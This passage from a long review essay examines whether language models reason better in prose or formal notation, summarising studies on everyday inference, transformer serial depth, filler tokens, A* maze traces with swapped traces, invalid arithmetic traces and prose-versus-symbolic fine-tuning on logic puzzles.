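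Harman also describes mock trials that show how revision can go wrong. Participants first gave their views on general matters, such as how reliable a certain kind of eyewitness identification is, and then judged a hard case. They disagreed about the verdict, but nearly all ended up very confident in their own, and their general views had shifted to fit it. A model that can revise its premises in prose could also adjust them to fit its conclusion. A checker would find no broken rule, because there was no rule about which premise to keep.

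### Everyday inference in reasoning models

If prose keeps the ordinary meanings of words, models that reason at length in prose should be good at everyday inference. To test this, Ozeki and colleagues wrote 200 short problems, twenty for each of ten patterns of inference. They asked whether one statement follows from another, and the model could answer yes, no or undetermined.

Four of the models were *reasoning models*, trained further to write a long chain of thought before they answer: two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss, Olmo 3.1 Think and a Qwen3 thinking model. The other three, from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, had no such training but were prompted to reason step by step. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched everyday judgment, from the lowest-scoring model in each group to the highest.

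| Kind of inference | Example | Reasoning models | Other models, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic and everyday judgment both accept it | If it rains, the ground is wet. It is raining. So the ground is wet. | 100 | 99–100 |
| Both reject it | It is raining. So it is raining and cold. | 100 | 81–100 |
| Only logic accepts it | You must tell the truth. So you must tell the truth or lie. | 3–23 | 25–67 |
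| Only everyday judgment accepts it | You may have cake or fruit. So you may have cake. | 12–40 | 48–93 |

The reasoning models made no errors where classical logic and everyday judgment agree, and they mostly followed logic where the two differ. They almost always accepted inferences such as the one from "2 + 2 does not equal 5" to "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside", which is valid in classical logic because an "if" sentence with a false first part is true whatever the second part is. The two Qwen models share a base model, yet on inferences valid only in classical logic, the thinking version matched everyday judgment 2.5% of the time and the other version 67%.

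Both groups reasoned in prose, so this result does not favor prose over logic. Nor does writing in English by itself preserve the ordinary meanings of English words. In one trace, the Qwen thinking model turned "if P then Q" into "not P or Q" during an informal monologue and worked out the answer from there. Training seems to have changed what "if" and "or" mean in the monologue, probably because so much of that training used mathematics and science.

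Not all of these answers are clearly wrong, either. The researchers asked the models whether one statement "follows from" another, and a logician would read that phrase strictly. When they asked instead what people would naturally infer, the Olmo and Qwen reasoning models gave the everyday answer to about 75% of the disputed problems, up from about 30%. The two gpt-oss models reached only about 50%. When asked for strict logic, all four models followed it at least 92% of the time. The everyday labels also come from the literature in logic and linguistics and from the researchers' own judgment, not from a survey. Some are debatable, such as the label that "You may take the train" implies you are also allowed not to.

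In the study, two annotators also read 34 traces from each Qwen model and marked whether they contained explicit signs of logical or everyday reasoning. Their agreement was 0.48 for the thinking model and 0.19 for the other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The other model was better at everyday inference, but its reasoning was harder to classify, which may mean it is also harder to check.

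### Does prose bring bad habits with it?

Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued in *Nature* in 2024 that language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought. If they are right, a model trained on language learns how people communicate, which may be a poor guide to how they reason. *On the Thinking-Language Modeling Gap in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this concern as a causal model.

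In the simplest case, two hidden facts, C₁ and C₂, together determine a conclusion A. A writer puts all three into words, in any order that reads well. For example, heating a gas (C₁) makes it expand (A) if the pressure stays constant (C₂). The writer could also mention the pressure before the expansion, and a human reader wouldn't mind.

The order does matter to a model that learns by predicting the next word. If A comes before C₂, the model has to predict A from C₁ alone, and the best it can do is to average over the possible values of C₂:

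Pr(A | C₁) = Σ Pr(C₂) · Pr(A | C₁, C₂), summed over the values of C₂

Suppose that in half of all texts about heating a gas, the pressure is constant and the gas expands, and in the other half a rigid container stops it from expanding. The model learns to predict expansion with probability 0.5 after "heating the gas". That matches the average across the texts, but it is wrong for any particular gas, which either expands or doesn't. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model learns to jump to the outcome without waiting for the condition that determines it.

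They also prove that a model can fail even if it knows exactly how A depends on C₁ and C₂. Let u be the probability that it reads both facts correctly from the words, and let V measure how far its answer would be off if it misread them. Then

error ≥ (1 − u)² · V² / 2

where "error" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. When the wording is perfectly clear to the model, u is 1 and the bound disappears. When the wording only hints at a fact, as "Bob came in" hints that a man came in, u can be lower.

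To test this, they gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, sentences such as "The manager promoted the housekeeper because she appreciated the dedication" and asked who "she" was. They made the problem easier by adding a sentence that ruled out the wrong person, or harder by adding irrelevant sentences about people eating fruit. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, accuracy was 76% in the easiest version and 48% in the hardest, which is no better than guessing between two people. Adding more irrelevant sentences always lowered accuracy. The helpful sentences improved it less reliably, and with some distractions present, the weaker hint worked better than the stronger one.

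Liu and colleagues then told the model to "echo" the relevant information, which should help with distractions, or to "expand" on it, which should help with unclear wording. Both usually improved accuracy, but echoing helped most, by 11 points, in the version with no distractions, which doesn't fit the theory very well.

A prompt combining the two instructions had mixed results on other problems. In one test, the model is given the numbers of Alice's brothers and sisters and must work out how many sisters her brother has, which means counting Alice herself. The prompt raised Qwen2-72B's accuracy from 9% to 52.5% but lowered Llama-3.1-70B's from 18% to 16.5%. DeepSeek-V3 already scored 99.5% with ordinary step-by-step prompting. On a set of law-school admission problems, the prompt helped little or not at all.

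These results show that wording can mislead a model, but they are weak evidence against reasoning in prose. The remedy also used prose, as the model restated the problem in clearer English before answering it. No model in the study reasoned in logic or a designed language. The problem of order isn't specific to English, because a notation that put conclusions before their premises would cause it too. DeepSeek-V3's score suggests that a stronger model can overcome at least some of these difficulties while still reasoning in prose.

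Xu and Zhang (2026) found further evidence that the human language a model thinks in affects its answers. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, they report that it changes how varied the answers are, and that pooling answers from several thinking languages covered a wider range of cultural knowledge and values.

### Rothschild on compression

In *Language and Thought*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2024) points out that the only AI systems that reason well across many subjects are those trained on large amounts of natural language. Systems trained on board games or images became very good at narrow tasks but did not become general reasoners. He says that a system that learned to predict videos sensibly without any training on language would refute his view.

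He says this is because language leaves out almost everything. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits to store. A low-quality, fifteen-second video of the theft takes about 12 million, most of which record details like the thief's jacket. Predicting the next word is much easier than predicting the next frame because there are far fewer possibilities and text already focuses on what people care about.

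This is also a reply to the view that language is only for communication. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that language is compressed because speech is slow, and that thoughts don't need compressing because the brain has plenty of capacity to move them. Rothschild answers that compression helps with inference as well as transmission. He doesn't claim that thought requires language, so he can accept most of the evidence that people think without it. When he revised the paper in May 2026, he added that reasoning models support his conclusion.

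But his comparison is between words and video, and formal logic is compact too. He does explain that compactness isn't enough, since chess notation is very compact but useless for anything except chess. A general logical language would not have that limitation if somebody supplied the vocabulary. He also argues, though, that models benefit from the huge amount of information people have written in a language, not just from the language itself. Cyc's staff had to write that information by hand, while models learn from trillions of tokens of existing text. Anyone who designs a new language for reasoning will have to get models to translate much of that text into it, mistakes included, or let them learn about the world in prose and use the new language only for their reasoning steps.

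## Does the meaning of the steps matter?

Advocates of designed languages and of prose both assume that written steps help a model because of what they mean. The steps may also help simply because every extra token gives the model another round of computation before it answers. If that were the only benefit, a row of dots would work as well as a proof, and the medium would matter only to people who read the trace. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) describes both explanations and reports that content matters more than length, at least on problems like those in the training data.

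### What a single pass can compute

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, which process text through a fixed number of layers. At each position in the text, a layer combines results that the layer below computed for that position and earlier ones. The model can work on thousands of positions at once, but results pass only from lower layers to higher ones, so the number of layers limits how many steps of a calculation it can do in sequence.

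Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measured this limit as the longest sequence of elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, that a model can perform between one token and the next. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the length of that sequence is at most 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. This bound is 11,662 operations at the model's maximum text length, and doubling the text adds 20. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that a similar measure mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years.

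A written token goes back in at the bottom layer, so the next pass can start from a result that the last pass reached at the top. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds for an input of length n:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve |
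| About log n | At most, problems that need about log n of working memory |
| About n | Among others, every problem for a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input once |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is some fixed power of n |

To prove what longer chains make possible, they showed that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each step of the machine. This part of the proof assumes an idealised form of attention (the operation that combines information from different positions) and a small change to how the layers rescale their inputs. The claim that written steps add power also depends on conjectures that most complexity theorists believe but have not proved. Li and colleagues reached a similar result for models that store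 numbers with less precision. As *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises it, written steps let a transformer with few layers solve problems that would otherwise need more layers as the problems grow.

### Five books on a shelf

Suppose five books stand in the order A B C D E, and there are two instructions. "Cycle" moves the first book to the far end. "Turn" moves the first book to third place. To find the order after cycle, turn, cycle, turn, a model can write:

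```
start   A B C D E
cycle   B C D E A
turn    C D B E A
cycle   D B E A C
turn    B E D A C
```

Each line depends only on the line above it and one instruction, so a single pass has little to compute. A thousand instructions would need a thousand lines, but no line would be harder to compute than these.

A model that answers at once has to do all this inside its layers. It can't just count the instructions, because their order matters. Two cycles followed by two turns, for example, give E C D A B. (If every instruction were a cycle, counting would be enough, since 1,002 cycles have the same effect as two.) It could combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. That is much faster, but a thousand instructions still take ten rounds and a million take twenty, so a model with a fixed number of layers can't handle a long enough list this way. The theory relies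 on several unproved conjectures, one of which is that no cleverer shortcut exists.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on this problem, using the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps, which include cycle and turn. Models that wrote the running order after every instruction were always right, even with 128 instructions. The researchers then let these models finish their chains, replaced the chains with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, and asked for the answer. Accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about what guessing among 60 arrangements would give (1.7%). Models trained to answer without a chain could follow about 8 instructions with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

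Models that learned to write only some of the running orders, with several instructions between one and the next, never did better than guessing. The theory allows for better results. A single pass can easily combine two instructions, so the obstacle was probably the training rather than the number of layers.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems don't depend on any particular language. A model could record the state of the shelf as letters, as an English sentence ("B is now first, then E"), as a number from 1 to 60, or in a code that only the model can use. The proofs require the written tokens to carry the state forward, but He and colleagues point out that their theorems don't require a chain to be faithful or readable.

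The theorems show that a transformer with suitable parameters can solve these problems, but not that training will find those parameters, and one medium could be much easier to learn than another. They also concern inputs that grow without limit, whereas the puzzle about Alex's access has only a few short premises, so one pass through a large model has plenty of depth for it.

### Rows of dots

In 2024 Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman showed that dots can sometimes replace meaningful steps. They trained small transformers on problems such as 3SUM, which asks whether any three items in a list add to zero. Models that wrote a row of dots before answering solved cases that models answering immediately could not. The models needed special training to use the dots.

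This result fits the theory. A model can check each group of three independently, so extra positions help by letting it do more checks at once. He and colleagues describe this as adding width, not depth. Dots don't help with the bookshelf, because a row of dots looks the same whatever order the books are in.

He and colleagues also tested larger reasoning models on mathematics, where nobody knows how much of the work is sequential. Replacing the finished chain with filler lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On the 2024 AIME, a harder competition, it lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 82 points. Shuffling the tokens of the chain lowered accuracy as much as erasing it, but shuffling whole sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points.

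The researchers shuffled the chain after the model had finished it, when some sentence usually contained the answer already, so the result doesn't show that the order of the argument is unimportant. When they kept only the first quarter, half or three quarters of Qwen3-32B's chain, the model solved 13%, 33% and 60% of the AIME problems, and the part they kept already stated the answer in 16%, 38% and 68% of cases. These experiments therefore show that the model takes its answer from the chain, but not which steps it needed to find that answer.

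### The maze experiment

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether the meaning of the steps matters, by training models on problems paired with traces from different problems. Each problem was a 30-by-30 grid with walls, a start and a goal, and the model had to write a legal path.

The traces came from A\*, a standard algorithm for finding routes. A\* keeps an open list of cells that it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells that it has explored. For each cell it records the number of moves from the start and an estimate of the moves still to go, which here is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. It always explores the open cell with the smallest total. If the start is (1, 3) and the goal is (2, 5), a trace could begin like this:

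```
create 1 3 c0 c3
close  1 3 c0 c3
create 1 2 c1 c4
create 1 4 c1 c2
close  1 4 c1 c2
```

"Create" puts a cell on the open list, and "close" moves it to the closed list. The last two numbers are the number of moves made so far and the estimated number remaining. A\* explores (1, 4) before (1, 2) because 1 + 2 is less than 1 + 4.

Since this notation has exact rules, the researchers could write a program that replays a trace and checks every line. The program rejects a trace that enters a wall, for example, or closes a cell that isn't on the open list. It also rejects a trace that leads to a different path from the one in the model's answer.

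The models had about 380 million parameters and started from random values, so they had no knowledge from earlier training. Each trained on 500,000 problems. Some models trained only on *Wilson mazes*, which have no loops, and others only on open, cave-like grids. For each kind of grid, one model learned from correct traces and another from *swapped* traces, which were real A\* traces taken from other problems in the set. In both cases, the final path was always correct for the given maze. Another model trained on Wilson mazes and their paths, without traces. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test problems that each model solved.

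| Training problems | Training traces | Wilson mazes | Mazes with long corridors | Caves carved by a random walk | Caves as in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson mazes | None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson mazes | Correct | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson mazes | Swapped | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Caves | Correct | 40.8 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Caves | Swapped | 45.8 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

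Training on traces greatly improved results, whether or not the traces belonged to the right maze. The swapped models never wrote a valid trace, yet they did about as well as the correct-trace models on Wilson mazes and much better on caves. On random-walk caves, which neither cave model had trained on, the swapped model solved 95.4% and the correct-trace model 62.1%. Repeating the training from different starting values narrowed the gap to 87.8% against 66.3%.

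Mixing correct and swapped traces worked worst. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 Wilson mazes, accuracy was 65% when a quarter of the traces were swapped, 62% when half were and 60% when three quarters were. When all of them were swapped, accuracy was at least as high as with only correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that it matters more for traces to be consistent than to be correct.

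They then trained the models with reinforcement learning from checked answers. The accuracy of the cave model with correct traces rose from 56% to 89% on its own kind of cave, but the share of its correct answers that came with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. This makes sense, since the reward depended only on the path. But the valid share doesn't always fall. In the Wilson model with correct traces, it rose slightly, from 97% to 98%, while accuracy on Wilson mazes rose from 80% to 90%.

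The length of a trace was also a poor guide to how hard the problem was. On Wilson mazes, the Wilson model wrote longer traces where A\* did, but on unfamiliar caves the correlation was only 0.02. The model solved five of 100 grids with no maze, where A\* can head almost straight for the goal, and it often kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

### How far the maze results go

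Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that traces don't help by being meaningful to a reader. Some of their results support a narrower conclusion, that correct answers usually come with valid traces on familiar problems but less often as the problems change. When the model trained on Wilson mazes with correct traces solved a Wilson maze, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time. In a separate test with fewer training mazes, 88% of correct answers had valid traces on mazes of familiar difficulty, but only 52% did on the hardest ones.

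The success of the swapped models also doesn't show that the other models ignored their traces, since two models can reach similar accuracy in different ways. A direct test would be to change a line of a correct trace and check whether the path changes, as in the faithfulness test described earlier. The closest evidence comes from the Wilson model. In 8% of its responses across all the tests, the trace followed the rules of A\* but the model then wrote a different path.

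The task may favour meaningless traces. The answer is a list of moves, so even a model with no trace works through the maze one written step at a time, but it lacks room to look ahead before the first move. A swapped trace provides thousands of extra positions for looking ahead, and may work much like a row of dots.

The pattern changed with a model already trained on ordinary text. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the A\* traces written as English sentences such as "Closing Node with coordinates (16,16)". The table again gives the percentage solved.

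| Training traces | Wilson mazes | Mazes with long corridors | Caves carved by a random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Correct | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Swapped | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

Valmeekam and colleagues regard these results as largely consistent with the others, because a model trained on swapped traces still did far better than one with no fine-tuning. But fine-tuning on answers alone is the fairer baseline, and compared with it, the swapped traces were useless or harmful. Correct traces helped a great deal on the mazes with long corridors, but not on the caves.

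In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke argues against drawing broad conclusions from small models of this kind. He criticises a different study from the same university, in which a model with 600,000 parameters learned to shift letters along the alphabet. He objects that such a model is too small to reason and doesn't use human language. He also thinks the task is computation rather than reasoning, since the model never has to choose between approaches or change course. The last objection applies less to A\*, which often abandons one route for another. The objections about size and language do apply to the maze models, and the results with Qwen3-8B give them some support.

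The A\* traces were formal, and the study didn't compare them with a learned monologue, so it can't show whether prose is more or less meaningful. It does show that formal training doesn't guarantee formal validity, because models that had seen only flawless traces still wrote invalid ones. The researchers could find those errors only because the notation was formal enough for a program to check.

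### The same question with ordinary text

In a companion study, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned existing models to answer questions about a passage. One passage lists the jobs of Morus Hasratyan, and the question is where else he worked while he was at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. A correct trace identifies the kind of question (one period falls during another) and quotes the relevant fact, that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. An incorrect trace gives the wrong kind of question and quotes an irrelevant fact, but the training example still ends with the right answer.

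The table shows the percentage of correct answers after each kind of training.

| Questions about | Model | No traces | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping dates | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Overlapping dates | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Overlapping dates | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| Web searches | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
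| Web searches | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| Simple stories | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| Simple stories | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Training on correct traces beat training on incorrect ones in four of the seven rows and lost in three. Bhambri and colleagues take this as evidence against the assumption that correct traces produce better answers. But training without traces beat training on correct ones in five rows. Most of these questions require the model to find only a fact or two, which it can often do in a single pass, so they are a poor test of whether written reasoning helps.

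Bhambri and colleagues also asked 100 people to rate traces for the questions about dates, with each person seeing only one type of trace. The short traces built by rule scored between 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5 for being easy to follow, predict and trust, while the long monologues of DeepSeek R1 scored between 3.3 and 3.5. Yet training on R1's monologues gave the highest accuracy for every model except Qwen3-8B. We can't tell from this experiment whether the monologue style contributed to that result, because R1 is a far stronger model than those trained on its traces, and its traces were much longer.

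### When the problems get longer

A better test would use problems that range from easy to very sequential. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), two of whom had also worked on the maze study, ran such a test with school arithmetic in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. Their problems come from iGSM, a program that generates questions about nested quantities, such as how many organs a salt marsh contains, given the number of manatees in each marsh and the number of organs of each type in each manatee. The arithmetic is modulo 23, so the numbers start again at 0 after 22. The program records which quantities each step should use, so it can check every line of a solution.

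The researchers trained small models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23. Besides correct, swapped and missing traces, they tried *scrambled* ones, which had the words and numbers of the earlier sentences in random order and left only the later sentences readable. A model that always answers "0" would score about 15%.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
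|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

Swapped traces do fairly well on average over all the problems up to 15 operations, but mostly because of the short problems, which the models can solve without any steps. At exactly 15 operations, the swapped-trace model scored close to what always answering "0" would score, and worse than the model with no traces. The theory would lead us to expect this, because a long calculation needs its own written intermediate results, and a trace from a different problem doesn't contain them.

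But the scrambled traces show that these results need not be readable. No scrambled trace passed the checker, but with 30% of the sentences scrambled, the model answered 75% of 15-operation problems correctly, three times as many as with no trace. With only the first 10% scrambled, it matched the correct-trace model's accuracy at every length. The scrambled part still contained the names and values for the right problem, and later sentences could build on them.

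Even the model trained on correct traces sometimes reached a correct answer through an invalid trace. This was true of 0.5% of its correct answers at 15 operations and 31.6% at 23 operations. Just over half of the invalid traces at 23 operations contained no arithmetic or grammatical error. Usually a step had used the wrong quantity. For example, a marsh may have 21 manatees, each with 21 salivary glands and 18 of another organ. To count one manatee's organs, the model should add its 21 glands to 18. If it adds the number of manatees to 18 instead, it gets the same total, and everything that follows is numerically correct.

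A trace can also suggest more planning than took place. Earlier researchers had noticed that iGSM models calculate only the quantities they need, and took this as a sign of planning. Puduppully and colleagues trained models on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, and those models mostly calculated every quantity too. When the researchers asked the original model about a different quantity in the same text, it more often included unnecessary steps, nearly all of which would have been useful for the original question.

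### Should we call it thinking?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), from the same group at Arizona State University, draw a general lesson from this work in *Position*. They urge other researchers to stop describing a model's intermediate tokens as reasoning or thinking. They accept that the tokens improve accuracy and that some passages may be readable. But they argue that readers can't rely on such passages, because a model trained on human text will produce phrases like "aha" and "wait a minute" whether or not anything corresponding happens inside it. They also cite an experiment in which people trusted answers more after seeing a trace or a summary of one, even when the answers were wrong.

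As an alternative, they suggest that we think of a trace as an addition to the prompt. If T is the problem and PA is the added text, training teaches the model to write a PA for which

P(right answer | T + PA) > P(right answer | T)

Both a valid proof and a string of nonsense could satisfy this inequality, so Kambhampati and colleagues see no reason to make models write readable traces if accuracy is the goal. They note that DeepSeek's first reasoning model mixed English and Chinese, and that retraining it to write more readable text lowered its accuracy.

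The inequality is so general that it rules out very little. A useful account of reasoning would also explain which kinds of added text help with which problems. The bookshelf and manatee examples suggest that when a problem requires a long sequence of dependent steps, the added text has to contain intermediate results, though these can be written in prose, formulas or a private code.

Kambhampati and colleagues recommend checking a model's solution instead of trusting its trace. This works well for mazes, because a program can check whether the path hits a wall. It works less well for a question such as whether Alex should have access, where the answer is a single word and only the reasons can be checked. It would also miss the mistake of the model that counted manatees as salivary glands, because the model's answer was right. The same mistake would give a wrong answer whenever the two numbers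 differed.

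## The same problems taught in prose and in symbols

The maze and arithmetic studies kept one notation and varied whether the traces belonged to the problems. Comparing media requires the same solutions in different notations. In *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to train copies of a model on the same logic problems, with solutions in English for one copy and in symbols for others. They then measured how often each copy was right and how good its steps were, using a set of measures they call FineLogic.

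### One proof written four ways

Three quarters of the training problems came from FLD, a set of generated puzzles with odd vocabulary. One puzzle asks whether it follows from six facts that a gingerroot is not catadromous. Four of the facts matter, shortened here:

1. If the wormhole shines chemoimmunology and is catadromous, the introitus is not macerative.
2. The introitus is macerative.
3. The wormhole shines chemoimmunology.
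4. If the wormhole is not catadromous, neither is the gingerroot.

The proof assumes that the wormhole is catadromous, reaches a contradiction, and concludes that it isn't. Here it is in two of the training styles, again slightly shortened. The letters a, b and c stand for the wormhole, the introitus and the gingerroot, and ⊥ marks a contradiction.

| Step | Prose | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assume the wormhole is catadromous. | B(a) |
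| 2 | It shines chemoimmunology and is catadromous. | A(a) ∧ B(a) |
| 3 | The introitus is not macerative. | ¬C(b) |
| 4 | The introitus is macerative. | C(b) |
| 5 | This is a contradiction. | ⊥ |
| 6 | The wormhole is not catadromous. | ¬B(a) |
| 7 | The gingerroot is not catadromous. | ¬B(c) |

There were four styles in all:

- *Prose* gives each conclusion as an English sentence.
- *Structured symbols* first assign a letter to every thing and property, then translate all the facts into formulas, and only then start the proof.
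- *Filtered symbols* do the same but leave out the facts that the proof doesn't need.
- *Direct symbols* go straight to the formulas without saying what the letters mean.

Each step of the prose proofs in this study has a number and a label, cites the facts or earlier steps it rests on, and reaches a conclusion without hesitation or backtracking. This prose is much closer to the small designed notation for the Alex puzzle than to a learned monologue, which reads like a person thinking aloud. The comparison of notations is cleaner because the prose and symbolic proofs have the same steps, but better results for prose here would not show that the monologue is also better than symbols.

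The puzzles are always in English, so a model that reasons in symbols also has to translate them first, and any translation mistakes count as errors in the symbolic style.

The training set had 9,500 FLD puzzles, most needing 0 to 15 steps, and 3,200 three-step ProntoQA puzzles. The models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, small open models from 2024 with 8 and 7 billion parameters.

### Prose gave more right answers, with one puzzle about the totals

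Llama answered 31.7% of the FLD test puzzles correctly before training, 67.5% after training on prose, and 63.2% after training on structured symbols. The gap between the two trained copies was wider on Multi-LogiEval, a collection that neither had trained on. Llama scored 40.5% on it before training, 71.3% after training on prose, and 59.7% after training on structured symbols. Untrained Llama scored 59.4% when the prompt included worked examples, almost the same as the copy trained on structured symbols.

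The training formats ranked in the same order for Qwen. Training on prose raised its Multi-LogiEval accuracy from 37.0% to 64.3%, while structured symbols raised it to 57.7%. Filtered symbols raised it to 61.0%, only 13 fewer correct answers than prose out of 390 problems. On five-step ProntoQA puzzles, prose training raised Qwen's accuracy from 90.6% to 97.4%, while structured symbols lowered it to 83.8% and direct symbols to 61.4%. Llama scored over 99% on these puzzles after training on either prose or structured symbols.

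FOLIO, the other unseen collection, showed little difference between the styles. Llama scored 54.7% before training, 57.1% after training on prose and 56.2% after training on structured symbols. On 203 problems, the gap between the last two scores is about two answers. The evidence that prose training generalises better therefore comes mainly from Multi-LogiEval.

Zhou and colleagues also claim that prose does better on long chains of reasoning. Their results by length, in percent correct, support this for only one of the two models:

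| Steps needed (FLD) | Llama, prose | Llama, structured | Llama, filtered | Qwen, prose | Qwen, structured | Qwen, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 72.0 | 93.5 | 74.5 | 68.0 |
| 4–7 | 72.5 | 78.5 | 73.0 | 78.5 | 65.5 | 59.5 |
| 8–11 | 52.0 | 65.0 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| 12–15 | 56.5 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 66.5 | 43.0 | 51.5 |
| 16–19 | 46.0 | 58.5 | 62.5 | 52.5 | 34.0 | 45.0 |

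Qwen did better with prose at every puzzle length, while Llama did better with structured symbols on puzzles of four or more steps. On puzzles longer than any in its training, Llama scored 12.5 points higher with structured symbols than with prose.

These figures also contradict Llama's totals of 67.5% for the prose copy and 63.2% for the structured copy. The test set has 200 puzzles in each row of the table, 1,000 in all, and 100 more whose right answer is "unknown". The prose copy solved 633 of the puzzles in the table, so its total could be at most 66.6%, even if it got all the "unknown" puzzles right. The structured copy solved 713, so its total must be at least 64.8%. Swapping the two totals would remove the contradiction and put symbols ahead of prose on FLD. Whichever figures are wrong, Llama's FLD results are poor evidence that prose is better, though Qwen's results don't have this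 problem.

### Valid, relevant and atomic steps

Zhou and colleagues judged each step by three tests, which the puzzle about Alex can illustrate:

- A step is *valid* if it follows from the lines it cites. "Alex isn't a manager, so Alex doesn't have access" fails.
- A step is *relevant* if a later step uses its conclusion. Deriving Manager(alex) → Access(alex) and then never using it fails.
- A step is *atomic* if it applies a single rule. Going straight from "every engineer has access" and "Alex is an engineer" to "Alex has access" fails, because it applies the general statement to Alex and draws the conclusion at once. In the six-line proof these were lines 5 and 6.

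A trace counts as valid, relevant or atomic only if every step in it is. The table shows the percentage of traces that met each criterion.

| Model | Training style | All valid | All relevant | All atomic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Prose | 40.9 | 8.5 | 13.0 |
| Llama | Structured symbols | 35.0 | 15.4 | 24.7 |
| Llama | Filtered symbols | 21.8 | 16.9 | 12.4 |
| Llama | Direct symbols | 33.7 | 10.2 | 25.1 |
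| Qwen | Prose | 27.6 | 5.4 | 8.5 |
| Qwen | Structured symbols | 35.3 | 9.1 | 19.8 |
| Qwen | Filtered symbols | 16.7 | 11.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen | Direct symbols | 19.7 | 0.3 | 11.9 |

Both models produced roughly twice the share of fully atomic traces when taught in structured symbols as when taught in prose. The prose examples broke the proof into the same small steps, so either the copies taught in prose merged steps on their own or the judge was stricter with English.

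The results only partly support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that symbolic training gives sounder chains of reasoning. Validity matters most for soundness, and on that measure prose led by 6 points in Llama, while structured symbols led by 8 in Qwen. Filtered symbols had the fewest valid traces in both models, and in Llama they were no more atomic than prose. Smaller steps make a trace easier to check, because the reader has only one rule to consider at a time, but they can still be invalid.

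A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged whether each step was valid and atomic. It agreed with human annotators on more than 98% of 200 steps, but a judge that wrongly rejected 2% of good steps would still fail a flawless ten-step proof about 18% of the time. A program could have checked the formulas without such errors, though not the English sentences. The measures also favour models that have learned this kind of proof. DeepSeek-R1 answered 77% of the FLD puzzles correctly, more than any of the trained copies, but only 13.1% of its traces were valid throughout.

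The researchers fitted simple classifiers to the models' internal states to see what the training had changed. After training in any style, a classifier could detect the final answer hardly any earlier in the trace than before. The training seems to have improved how the models wrote out their steps, rather than their ability to guess the answer before writing them out. Prose training also made it easier to read from Llama's internal state which steps could come next, with a score of 51.5, compared with 36.1 after training on structured symbols. In Qwen, the same score stayed within about two points of its starting value for every style.

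### Programs transferred best

Models can also reason in formal languages other than first-order logic, and they have been trained on much more text in some of these languages than in others. *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared prose with three notations on 66 kinds of task. Two were Python and the input language of Z3, a widely used solver. The third, which I will call the constraint format, lists variables, their possible values and the conditions they must meet. For a puzzle about books on a shelf, it would list each book's position as a variable with possible values from 1 to 5, and state that no two positions are equal and that book A is to the left of book B.

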